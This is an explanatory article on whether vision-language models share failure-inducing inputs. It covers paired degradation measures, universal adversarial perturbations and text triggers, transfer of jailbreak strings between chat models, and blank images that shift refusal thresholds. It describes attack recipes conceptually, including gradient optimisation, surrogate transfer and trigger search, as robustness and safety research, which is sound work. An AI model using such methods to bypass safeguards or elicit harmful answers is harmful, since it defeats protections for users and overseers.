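# Do vision-language models fail on the same inputs? The evidence for and against a shared adversarial trigger

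## How an added image can make a model fail

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to read charts, answer questions about documents and find objects in street scenes. The image usually helps, but it can also make the model fail. A model may answer a typed question correctly but get it wrong when an unrelated picture is attached, or it may solve a typed problem but fail on an image of the same words. Researchers have found such failures in many models. It is much less clear whether the models fail on the same inputs, so that one image or one kind of image could make them all fail, or whether each model has its own weaknesses.

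### From an image and a question to an answer

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a connector converts those lists into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLM whose parts are easy to tell apart, because the researchers built it by joining two finished models that had never been used together. The encoder, from Kimi K2.6, has about 400 million parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts in training). The language model, GLM-5.2, has 743 billion and could not process images. The researchers left both unchanged and trained only the connector, which has about 50 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth as many as the language model.

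One item from *MoGround*, a set of test questions by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), shows what happens as a model works towards an answer. The question asks for the colour of the flag flying from the mast in a painting, and the options are white, pink (the correct answer), yellow and blue.

The encoder divides the painting into small patches and produces a vector, a list of numbers, for each patch. The connector takes these vectors one at a time and maps each into the space where the language model represents words. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of its own, called an embedding. After the connector has done its work, a patch of painted flag has the same format as the embedding of a word, and it is usual to call it a visual token. In the notation of Lee and colleagues, with x for the image, q for the question and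 a for the answer:

V = E(x),  Z = P(V),  p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

Here E is the encoder, P is the connector and f is the language model. The square brackets mean that the visual tokens and the embedded question are concatenated into one sequence, from which the language model computes a probability for each possible next token. For multiple-choice items, Zhou and colleagues take the letter from A to D with the highest probability as the answer.

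Nothing in this design marks the image as optional. The language model uses attention, in which each position in the sequence draws on other positions, and a blank white picture fills positions just as a painting does. The model has to have learned to disregard an irrelevant picture. The order of the image and the request also matters. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* that in a model that works from left to right, an image placed after the request cannot change how the model processes the request. It can only have an effect later, at the positions where the model settles on its reply.

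Widely used models follow the same plan but use different parts. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a family of models that combine an encoder called SigLIP-2 with a Qwen3 language model. Their connector, a small two-layer network, merges each two-by-two block of encoder outputs into one visual token. The developers first trained the connector alone and then all three parts together. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), from an open community project, describes a model that also uses a Qwen3 language model and a similar connector, but has a different encoder, RICE-ViT. Two VLMs can therefore share one part and differ in another, which makes it harder to predict whether they will fail on the same inputs.

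Vision-language models differ in how they pass images to the language model. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) distinguishes two main connector designs: resamplers, which compress the image into a limited number of tokens (64 in an early model called Flamingo), and simple projections, which keep a token for every patch. Some models also feed visual information into the language model at more than one depth, and *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) identifies three ways of doing this among the nine models it covers. Qwen3-VL, for example, uses a technique called DeepStack to add features from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. Other models have no separate encoder, so two of them could not share one. The model in *From Pixels to Words* (2026) passes image patches through a light embedding step into the same network that handles the words.

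### Counting only the failures that the change caused

Modality-induced degradation is a drop in a model's performance that comes from adding, changing or switching an input channel (image or text) while the task stays the same. To measure it, researchers use a paired comparison: they give one model the same item twice, once without the change and once with it. If s_f(x) is the score of model f on item x, and x′ is the same item after the change, then the degradation on that item is

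D_f(x) = s_f(x) − s_f(x′)

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, D_f(x) is 1 when the change turned a right answer into a wrong one, 0 when both answers were right or both were wrong, and −1 when the change corrected a wrong answer.

The same painting also gives an example where the unneeded addition is text. Its caption in *MoGround* is about two scenes from Greek mythology on the walls of a ballroom and does not mention the flag's colour. Suppose a model answers "pink" from the image and question alone, but "yellow" when the caption is added. The image, question and options are the same, so the caption must have caused the change, and D_f(x) is 1.

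A model's failure set is the set of items with D_f(x) = 1, meaning those the model gets right without the change and wrong with it. Items the model already got wrong are excluded because the change cannot have caused those errors. Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) apply a related rule in *Same Content, Different Answers*, which presents each question in several formats. They leave out questions that a model fails in every format, since these "represent inability rather than inconsistency". Zhou and colleagues likewise compute each model's rate only over the items that the model can answer from the relevant channel alone.

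Each model therefore has its own pool of items that could end up in its failure set, and a weak model's pool may be nearly empty. In *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026) asked models to draw boxes around objects in photographs. Two of the models, Gemma-3-4B-IT and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, failed on at least 95% of the unaltered inputs. The researchers excluded them from parts of the study because too little was left to analyse.

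The size of the failure set also differs from the drop in accuracy. A model might answer 80 of 100 questions correctly without an image, then lose 10 of those and gain 4 of the 20 it had missed when the image is added. Its accuracy would fall by 6 points, from 80% to 74%, but its failure set would have 10 items, or 12.5% of the questions it first answered correctly. Zhou and colleagues make the same distinction about their own figures, because captions repaired some answers and spoiled others. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the added text or image as a causal intervention on one input and record a 1 whenever the model's answer changes. This measures how easily an irrelevant input sways a model, but it includes repairs and changes from one wrong answer to another.

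Some tasks don't have a plain right or wrong answer. Weissl and colleagues score a predicted box from 0 to 1 by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. With such a score, someone has to choose how large a drop counts as a failure. When a model may refuse a request, the correct behaviour depends on the request. Zhang and colleagues count two outcomes as failures: the model refuses a harmful request as text but answers it with an image attached, or it answers a harmless request as text but refuses it with the image.

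In a paired comparison, attaching a photograph changes three things at once. It makes the input longer, indicates that there is a picture to consider, and adds whatever the photograph shows. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) separates these changes in a task where the model rates how concrete a word is, or how easily the word calls up a mental image. The word and the instructions stay fixed, and only the visual input varies: no image, a white image, random noise, a photograph that belongs to another word, or a photograph that matches. If white and matching images had the same effect, the content of the photograph would probably not be the cause.

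Even a careful comparison contains some noise. Zhang and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token and should in principle give the same output every time, yet repeated runs still differed slightly. The overall results barely changed, but a single item that flips once may have flipped by chance. This matters more for listing the failing items than for estimating an average.

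### Four ways to change the input

Researchers have studied four rather different changes under headings such as robustness, consistency and safety, and it is easy to run them together.

The simplest method is to add an image that the task does not need. Zhang and colleagues take written requests that do not mention an image, such as how to create an online persona for a harmless prank, and attach a plain white canvas of 1024 by 768 pixels.

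A second change is to show text as a picture. Van Sprang and colleagues give a model a small system of equations as typed text, and then the same equations as a picture of black characters on a white background. Since the model might misread the picture, they also ask it to transcribe the text, and they compare answers only where the transcription is correct.

Natural corruption imitates the ways inputs degrade in ordinary use. Camera blur, fog and compression can degrade images, and prompts can contain errors. Examples in Weissl and colleagues include "pebper" for "pepper" and "ella font" for "elephant", the sort of errors that speech recognition might produce.

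The last change is an optimised perturbation, a pattern that an algorithm computes to make a model fail. The altered photograph may look the same as the original to a person. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a 2023 case in which researchers computed such images to make Google's assistant Bard misdescribe them.

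Natural corruption and optimised perturbation can overlap. The testing tool of Weissl and colleagues uses mostly everyday corruptions such as blur, fog and misspellings, but it searches for the mixture and strength that hurt a given model's performance while changing the input as little as possible. Each model therefore faces a corruption chosen to suit its own weaknesses, unlike in a test that applies the same level of fog to every model.

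### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example closely resembles an ordinary input, but someone has altered it to make a model get it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits the term to Szegedy and colleagues, who showed that such inputs could easily fool neural networks that classify images. An attack is targeted if it aims for a particular wrong output, and untargeted if any wrong output will do.

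The standard recipe for an untargeted attack, as Jain and colleagues set it out, is an optimisation problem:

choose δ to maximise L(F(X + δ), Y)  subject to  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

X is the original input, δ the perturbation, F the model and Y the correct output. The loss, L, measures how far the model's output is from the correct one. The limit ε keeps the perturbation small. Under one common measure of size, an ε of 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale means no colour value in any pixel may change by more than 8. A typical algorithm calculates how to change each pixel to raise the loss, takes a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats.

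That calculation needs white-box access, which means that the attacker has the model's architecture, its parameters and whatever else the calculation requires. NIST notes that this is a strong assumption, used mainly to test a system against the worst case.

With black-box access, the attacker can send inputs and see outputs but knows little or nothing else. People who attack a commercial service over the internet are usually in this position. Gray-box access falls between white-box and black-box access. Jain and colleagues consider it especially relevant to multimodal models, because a closed product may contain a vision encoder that anyone can download.

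A surrogate model is one that the attacker has inside access to and uses as a stand-in for a closed model. The attacker optimises the perturbation on the surrogate and then tries it on the target. If it works there too, the attack has transferred. The attack on Bard used this method, with vision encoders as the surrogates.

### Why an average drop in every model is not enough

Suppose that three models each answer the same 100 questions correctly, and that each loses 10 points of accuracy when a blank image comes with the question. The equal drops don't show whether the models failed on the same questions. All three may have failed on the same 10, in which case something about those questions deserves study, and testing one model would have been enough to find them. Or each model may have failed on a different 10. The models would then share a sensitivity to blank images but no failing question,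 and a list of one model's failures would include none of the other two's.

Weissl and colleagues warn that two models with similar failure rates may differ a good deal in how they respond to altered images and altered text.

A small average is also an unreliable sign that the image had no effect. Repairs offset failures in the mean of D_f(x), so a model that loses 10 correct answers and gains 10 others shows no drop, even though its failure set contains 10 items. This could happen in practice, since Jiang and colleagues found that matching photographs often improved ratings of concrete words and worsened ratings of abstract ones.

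## What a single trigger would mean

The idea that one fixed alteration could make a model fail on almost any input comes from research on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories. Researchers could already compute a perturbation, a small change to the image, that made a classifier fail on one particular photograph. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) asked in *Universal adversarial perturbations* whether a single small pattern would work on nearly all photographs.

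Their algorithm starts with an empty pattern and goes through a set of photographs one at a time. If adding the current pattern to a photograph doesn't change the classifier's label, the algorithm calculates the smallest extra change that would, adds it to the pattern, and trims the result to the size limit. It keeps going until the pattern changes enough labels. The researchers used 10,000 photographs to compute each pattern and 50,000 others to test it. No colour value could change by more than 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, yet the patterns for six networks changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels.

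On a network called CaffeNet, a universal pattern changed 85% of labels, while random patterns of the same overall size changed 10%. The researchers attributed this difference to regularities in how the network separates its categories. They looked at the direction in which the smallest change alters each photograph's label and found that these directions were strongly correlated across photographs. A random pattern that combined only the 100 most important directions changed nearly 38% of labels.

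A network can also have many universal perturbations. The researchers obtained five for a network called GoogLeNet by shuffling the photographs. These perturbations looked alike but were numerically almost unrelated.

### The definition

Write f(x) for the output of model f on input x. A perturbation δ, with ε again as the limit on its size, is universal for f if

‖δ‖ ≤ ε  and  f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) for at least a share 1 − ξ of inputs x

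With ξ = 0.2, for example, δ has to change the output on at least 80% of inputs. The same pattern can be universal under one choice of ε and ξ but not another. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) therefore recommends, strictly speaking, including both parameters in the name, though hardly anyone does. In practice, researchers use a finite test set to estimate the share of inputs whose output changes, and call it the fooling rate, as in *BackWeak* (2025).

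Like the measure Cai and colleagues use, the fooling rate counts every changed output, including those that were already wrong. A model that already makes many errors could therefore have a high fooling rate but a small failure set.

It is also harder to judge whether a trigger has worked on a model that answers in sentences, because two captions can differ in wording and mean the same thing. *Doubly-Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2024) measures how similar a VLM's answers are with and without the perturbation, and counts a success when the similarity falls below a threshold. Whether a perturbation counts as "universal" therefore depends partly on the threshold chosen.

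### From pixels to words

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) attacks text by adding words, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. It defines a universal trigger as a sequence of tokens that makes a model give a chosen output when added to any input from a dataset. Trigger length plays the role of ε, since longer triggers work better but are easier to notice. The search starts from a sequence such as "the the the" and repeatedly swaps in tokens that make the chosen output more likely across a batch of examples.

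Three words that the search found, "zoning tapping fiennes", cut a model's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

The researchers also tested their triggers on models not used in the search, with mixed results. In one task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers searched for trigger words on two models and tested them on a third. Putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence cut the third model's accuracy from 90.88% to 0.50% on pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first. Triggers for questions about a passage transferred much less consistently. A trigger for "who" questions produced the chosen answer 48.3% of the time on the model used in the search, but only 4.2% of the time on another model. A trigger for "why" questions worked 31.6% of the time on the search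 model and 49.7% on the other.

A fairly simple explanation for the success of "nobody" is that it was the word most strongly associated with contradiction in the training data. Wallace and colleagues found that they could skip the search and pick words from the dataset's statistics. "No" alone reduced one model's accuracy on the same kind of pair to 2.26%. All the models were trained on the same dataset, so they could all have learned the same shortcut. The researchers left triggers that work across datasets for later study.

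Researchers soon extended universal attacks to speech and speaker recognition (*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack*, 2021). In 2023 Zou and colleagues used a similar search to find text strings that made chat models comply with harmful requests, and many people concluded that a string found on one model would work on others.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested on 13 open models whether strings found on one model work on others. They measured how much the share of harmful answers rose when they appended a string to the requests. Strings found on Vicuna and Guanaco had some effect on a few other models, but the average rise was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Strings did not transfer between the smaller and larger Llama 2 chat models in either direction.

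Some of these results are a weak test of whether models share a trigger, because some of the models were hard to attack. Strings optimised directly on Llama2-13B-Chat raised its harmful answers by only 4 points on average, and a string that barely works on the model it was optimised for is unlikely to work on others. Meade and colleagues also used only one search method, with at most 24 hours for each string. They say this method doesn't reliably find transferable triggers, but they don't claim that none exist.

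These experiments tested classifiers that are now about a decade old and chat models from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages should not be taken as estimates for current systems. But people are still confused about what "universal" means.

### Across inputs or across models

Meade and colleagues called their triggers "not universal" because they failed across models, but the triggers were often universal in the sense of Wallace and colleagues, meaning that they worked across inputs. Many triggers found using 25 requests also worked on new requests, including ones from quite different domains such as hate speech. This was particularly true of models that had learned to refuse from examples alone.

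The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025), has a different title and more careful wording. In describing what people believed, it replaces "universally transferable" with "highly transferable". *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) uses "universal" in the older sense, in which a trigger is independent of the input and specific to a given model.

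Other authors have used the words differently. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their perturbations "doubly universal", meaning across images and, to some extent, across networks. Kim and colleagues use almost the same phrase for a perturbation that works across images and the questions asked about them, and they optimise a separate one for each vision encoder. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) treats "universal" and "transferable" as two separate properties. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, distinguish four kinds of transfer, across images, datasets, models and tasks.

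Much of the confusion comes down to the order of two quantifiers:

(1) For every model f, there is a δ that is universal for f.

(2) There is a δ that is universal for every model f.

Statement (1) allows a different perturbation for each model, while statement (2) requires a single perturbation that works on all of them. If (2) is true, so is (1), but no amount of evidence for (1) settles whether (2) is true. For example, a researcher who successfully attacks twenty models, each with a perturbation computed for that model, has shown that all twenty are vulnerable but not whether they share a trigger.

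Whether a perturbation counts as a single trigger depends heavily on the share of inputs it must fool, as results for the six classifiers from 2016 show. The table gives the fooling rate of each network's own perturbation on that network and its lowest rate on any of the other five.

| Network used to compute the perturbation | Fooling rate on that network | Lowest rate on another network |
|---|---|---|
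| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% |

If a perturbation must change 75% of labels to count as universal, each of the six networks has one, but none of these perturbations is universal for all six networks. With a 50% threshold, the perturbations from VGG-16 and VGG-19 both are. Those two were also the weakest on their own networks, so a perturbation's strength on its own network doesn't reliably predict its strength on others.

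Even the lowest figure in the table, 39.2%, is well above the 10% that random noise achieved on CaffeNet, so the networks had something in common. They also sorted pictures into the same 1,000 categories, which makes this a fairly favourable case for a shared trigger. *One Perturbation Is Enough* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) found that the 2016 method did poorly on models that match images with text, especially models that had not been attacked directly.

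### Four grades of sharing

The claim that one pattern breaks every model is much stronger than the claim that every model has weaknesses. Models may do worse under the same condition, struggle with the same kind of item, fail on the same individual items, or fail under the same optimised perturbation, and each of these possibilities needs separate evidence.

Models share a harmful condition if the same change, such as attaching an image, makes many of them fail on items they otherwise handle correctly, even if the items differ from model to model. Paired comparisons would support the claim that such a condition exists if many models showed more new failures than repeated runs produce by chance. Models with no such excess would count against the claim, and many of them would make it false.

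A shared kind of item means that every model fails more often on the same category of input, such as long questions or abstract words, than on other inputs. Researchers have to choose the category before they see the failures, because almost any list of failures will fit some description afterwards. The claim is wrong if different models fail mostly in different categories, or if the failures are spread evenly across categories.

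The word-rating experiment by Jiang and colleagues partly supports this kind of sharing, since abstract words are a weak spot for several models but not all. Adding a matching ImageNet photograph increased errors in rating the concreteness of abstract words in three of the five VLMs (Gemma 3, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL). It reduced them in Pixtral and, very slightly, in LLaVA 1.5.

To test whether models fail on the same individual items, researchers have to compare the sets of questions that each model gets wrong. The models count as sharing failing items only if the same questions appear in several sets more often than chance and the general difficulty of the questions would explain.

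An optimised perturbation is shared if it causes failures in models that were not used to compute it, and does so far more often than random noise of the same size. One good example is enough to show that such a perturbation exists for a given group of models. Showing that none exists is much harder, because even if one pattern fails to transfer, a better search might find one that does. Huang and colleagues, for instance, optimise a single pattern against many encoders, and it has some effect on VLMs outside that group, though a very uneven one.

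An invented example shows how these can differ. Models A and B both correctly answer twelve typed questions, with questions 1 to 6 about arithmetic and 7 to 12 about geography. A tester then attaches a picture to every question. The first three rows show alternative outcomes with a plain white picture, and the last row continues from the third.

| Picture | A fails on | B fails on | What A and B share |
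|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 | The condition |
| White | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | The condition and the kind of item |
| White | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | The condition, the kind of item and the items themselves |
| White plus a pattern optimised on A | 1 to 12 | 1, 2, 3 | Nothing further, because the pattern has no effect on B |

The drop in accuracy is the same in the first three rows. In the last row, the pattern is universal for A but does not work against B, even though the two models fail on exactly the same questions when the picture is plain.

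An optimised perturbation can fool two models without making them fail on the same inputs. For example, a pattern could make model A fail on questions 1 to 6 and model B on questions 7 to 12, with no failing question in common. Some overlap is certain only when the two fooling rates add up to more than 100%. The VGG-19 pattern changed 77.8% of labels on VGG-19 and 53.6% on GoogLeNet, so at least 31.4% of the photographs must have changed label on both.

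### An ordinary photograph as a trigger

Every perturbation so far came from a deliberate search, except the words that Wallace and colleagues took from dataset statistics. In research on backdoors, the subject of *BackWeak*, "trigger" means something even narrower, a pattern that an attacker has trained a model to misbehave on. The word less obviously fits an everyday photograph that nobody optimised and no model has learned to respond to.

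Zhang and colleagues tested such a photograph. They attached it to each of 1,974 written requests and gave these to 17 VLMs, some with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings in all. They measured each model's refusal threshold, meaning how readily it declines requests, harmless and harmful ones together. With the photograph attached, some models refused more and others refused less.

Like a universal trigger, the photograph is fixed, and a person can attach it to any request without access to the model. The usual paired comparison can measure its effect.

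The size limit has no clear meaning here, because a typed request contains no image to alter slightly. The effect is also much smaller than the definition requires. Even the blank canvas in the same study, which on average had about as much effect as the photograph, changed the refusal rate by at most 34 percentage points on either set of requests. A trigger in the sense of Wallace and colleagues also pushes the model towards one chosen output, whereas this photograph made some models stricter and others more compliant. An attacker who had tried it on one model would not know which of these effects it would have on the next.

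An optimised perturbation and the photograph differ most in what happens when another image replaces them. Replacing an optimised perturbation with random noise removes most of the effect, as it did on CaffeNet. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the photograph with the blank canvas, most of the effect remained, and the two sets of shifts had a correlation of 0.97 across the 22 settings. In most models, the shared element was therefore the presence of an image, and the particular photograph was incidental. GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning off was one exception. The photograph made it noticeably less inclined to refuse, while the blank canvas hardly changed its behaviour, so something in the photograph probably did matter there.

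It is therefore reasonable to call the photograph a trigger as shorthand for "an image was attached", but misleading if the term suggests that this picture affects models in a way other images don't. Whether anyone optimised the picture is a less useful test, because the word "no" had an effect that came from its particular history in the training data, even though nobody optimised it against a model.

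The content of a photograph can matter a great deal in other tasks. Jiang and colleagues found that ratings often rose consistently when the photographs matched the words, but not when they were mismatched. Because the rise depends on this pairing, a single fixed photograph, which can match only a few words, could not produce it across the whole list.

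## How to tell whether two models fail on the same items

It is easy to count the questions that two models both get wrong, but harder to decide whether that number is high. The more often two models fail, the more failures they will share by chance, so a given number of shared failures is stronger evidence of a connection when both models rarely fail.

### Overlap and chance

Jaccard overlap is the number of items that both models fail on, divided by the number that at least one fails on. If A and B are the two sets of failed items,

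J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is 0 when the lists have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical.

Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions. Each fails on 200, and both fail on 100.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 700 | 100 |
| Model A wrong | 100 | 100 |

If two models each fail on 200 questions and 100 of those questions are the same, each model shares half of its failures with the other. The overlap is only 0.33, because it is the 100 shared failures divided by the 300 questions that at least one of the models fails.

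If the two models failed independently, model B, which fails on 20% of all questions, would also fail on about 20% of the 200 that model A fails, which is 40. At least one model would then fail on 360 questions, and the overlap would be 40/360, or 0.11. The overlap in the table is therefore three times what we would expect by chance.

The same reasoning works for any error rate e. Two independent models both fail on a share e² of the questions, and at least one fails on 2e − e², so

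J_chance = e² / (2e − e²) = e / (2 − e)

For models with different error rates a and b, the chance overlap is ab / (a + b − ab).

The formula gives 0.33 when e is one half, so an overlap of 0.33 is no evidence of shared failures between models that are wrong half the time. If the models are usually right, the same overlap is strong evidence that they share failures.

| Error rate of each model | Overlap expected by chance | Kappa if the observed overlap is 0.33 |
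|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.375 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0 |

The last column uses Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that subtracts chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied it to the errors of people and image classifiers and called the result error consistency. Let c_obs be the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp the share expected if they were independent. Then

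κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

In the example, the models are both right on 700 questions and both wrong on 100, so c_obs is 0.80. Independent models would both be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so c_exp is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375. Kappa is 0 when models fail independently, 1 when they fail on exactly the same questions, and negative when each tends to succeed where the other fails.

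Unless we subtract the agreement expected by chance, agreement between two models mostly reflects their accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that two observers who are each right 95% of the time, and whose errors are independent, agree on 90.5% of items.

Geirhos and colleagues found that classifiers share many errors. Among the networks they tested on 160 line drawings, the highest kappa was 0.793, between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network of a different design. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, kappa was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. The researchers consider consistent errors necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems use the same strategy.

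To judge whether a result could be due to chance, they simulated many pairs of independent observers and looked at the range of values. In the example with 1,000 questions, chance would nearly always produce between about 30 and 50 shared failures, so 100 is far outside the range.

Kappa corrects for how often each model fails, but not for differences in difficulty between questions. If 40% of the questions were an independent coin toss for each model and no model ever missed the rest, two models would each fail on 20% of all questions and both fail on 10%, as in the table. The models would share only a kind of question that is hard for both. Kappa computed on the hard questions alone would be 0.

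Very unequal failure rates cause a different problem, because the overlap can't exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger. *TokenSwap* (2026), a benchmark that replaces words in questions with pictures, reports drops ranging from 4.2% for Gemini-3-Flash to 47.4% for InternVL2-8B. If those were the shares of a common set of questions that each model newly failed, neither the overlap nor kappa could exceed 0.09, even if the weaker model failed on every question the stronger one did. The share of the stronger model's failures that the weaker model repeats is more informative in such cases.

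### Items that only one model could solve

Two models' failure sets usually come from different pools, because each set includes only the questions that model could answer without the trigger. This can hide a shared trigger. Suppose an added image makes both models fail on the same 200 questions. Without the image, model A can answer 160 of them, model B can answer 100, and both can answer 80. The failure sets then have 160 and 100 items, with 80 in common. The overlap, measured as the items in both sets divided by the items in either, is 80/180, or 0.44. Among the 80 questions that both models could answer, the overlap is 1.

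Calculating chance from the wrong pool of questions can also make two models seem to share more failures than chance predicts. Suppose two models can both answer the same 500 of 1,000 questions, and an image then makes each fail on a random 100 of those 500. They will share about 20 failures, for an overlap of 0.11. A researcher who calculated chance from all 1,000 questions would use a failure rate of 10%, expect an overlap of 0.05, and conclude that the models share twice as many failures as chance predicts. The correct rate is 20%, at which chance alone would produce about 20 shared failures.

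Comparing the models only on items that both get right before the change fixes both problems. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) does this for two models of very different size. However, only 38.2% of the questions from one of its two datasets met the condition, and Erol warns that these may be the visually simpler ones. Adding more models shrinks the set of shared items further.

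### Failures that come and go

Random differences between repeated runs limit how far two models' failures can overlap. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial VLMs twice on 1,145 questions about photographs, without changing anything between runs. Their figures imply that Claude 4.5 Haiku failed on 249 questions the first time and 261 the second. It failed 234 of these both times, out of 276 that it failed at least once, so its overlap with itself was 0.85. The same calculation gives 0.83 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.76 for GPT-5 Nano. Two different models with identical weaknesses would overlap about as much as one model does with itself, so the practical ceiling is near these values rather than 1.

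Random changes matter even more for failure sets, which are smaller than the full list of errors. Between 2.1% and 3.0% of the answers that were right in the first run were wrong in the second. If an image appeared to spoil 5% of right answers in a single run, about half of those failures could be random. Hou and colleagues therefore ask each question three times when comparing models, and count a failure only if all three answers are wrong.

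Wrong answers that become right after a harmful change can be another sign of noise. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) degrades images and counts how many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. On MMMU-Pro, a test that depends heavily on reasoning, corruptions of graded severity turned only 1.2 to 1.6 right answers wrong for every wrong answer they turned right. Some of the improvements may be real, but a ratio this close to one suggests that many answers were already borderline. On another test, MMBench, the ratio for the Molmo2 models was about 4.

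Small changes in wording have a similar effect. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, asked 13 VLMs to label how a phrase is used in a sentence. Deleting one paragraph of the instructions, with everything else fixed, changed 11.6% of the labels.

Still, *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) finds that newer models, including GPT-6.1 and Sonnet 5.5, tend to repeat their errors from call to call when listing what is in an image. It also tests whether a second call can catch these errors. In one setting, another call to the same model caught 40% to 50% of the remaining errors, while a call to a different model caught 68% to 78%. Much of this gap arose because the different model set more items aside as doubtful. When both checks accepted the same share of items, their rates of missed errors differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The gap is therefore weaker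 evidence than it first appears that two different models share fewer errors than two calls to the same model.

### From pairs to many models

Overlap between pairs says surprisingly little about whether any item defeats a whole group. Take three models that each fail on 200 questions:

- A fails on questions 1 to 200.
- B fails on questions 101 to 300.
- C fails on questions 1 to 100 and 201 to 300.

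Every pair of models shares 100 failures and has an overlap of 0.33, as in the first example, but there is no question that all three models fail. The three pairwise figures would be the same if all three models failed the same 100 questions and each failed another 100 that the other two answered correctly.

The set of questions that all the models fail also shrinks as models are added, for reasons that have little to do with shared weaknesses. Five independent models with an error rate of 20% would all fail on fewer than one question in 1,000. Random variation in the models' answers can also hide real common failures. If ten models each independently get a question wrong 90% of the time, all ten will miss it in only about 35% of trials.

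Finding no item that every model fails on is only weak evidence against shared failures, because eight out of ten models failing on the same question can still be more overlap than chance would predict. A better test is to count how many models fail on each item and compare that distribution with the one expected if the models failed independently.

### Three commercial models on the same questions

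The clearest overlap figures for VLMs come from Hou and colleagues, who sought errors that a short written hint could prevent in several models at once. They gave 17,056 multiple-choice questions about photographs to GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku, and compared the questions each model got wrong in all three attempts. The Jaccard overlap between pairs of models was 0.32 to 0.37.

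The models' error rates determine how much their failures would overlap by chance. On the separate set of 1,145 test questions, with one attempt each, Claude 4.5 Haiku was wrong 21.8% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 17.1% and GPT-5 Nano 15.6%. If models with these error rates failed independently, their overlaps would be 0.09 to 0.11. The observed overlaps are more than three times as large. The overlap expected by chance is probably even lower on the 17,056 questions, because a model is less likely to be wrong three times in a row than once, although this assumes the two sets are about equally difficult.

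If each model failed on 18% of the questions, which is close to the average, these overlaps would give a kappa of roughly 0.37 to 0.44, and each model would share about half of its failures with any other model. That agreement is well above chance but well below the kappa of 0.76 to 0.85 when each model is compared with itself.

On about 71% of the 17,056 questions, all three models answered correctly. If they failed independently at their test-set error rates, that share would be only 55%. Failures evidently cluster on certain questions, which leaves more questions that all three get right.

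The study also tested whether the models fail for the same reason, using GPT-5 to sort each wrong answer into one of 12 categories, such as miscounting, misreading text or confusing left and right. When two models both failed on a question, GPT-5 gave their errors the same label 71% to 76% of the time.

This result is harder to interpret than the overlap, because GPT-5 saw the question each time. An error on a question about how many chairs there are will probably be labelled a counting error, whatever went wrong inside the model. Some agreement is also inevitable if one category is common. If half of each model's errors were of one type and the rest were spread evenly over the other 11, unrelated labels would match about 27% of the time. Some error types are about that common. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six models to follow a wire past its neighbours,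 and jumps to a nearby wire made up 40% to 54% of the errors. Two models could easily make that mistake on different pictures.

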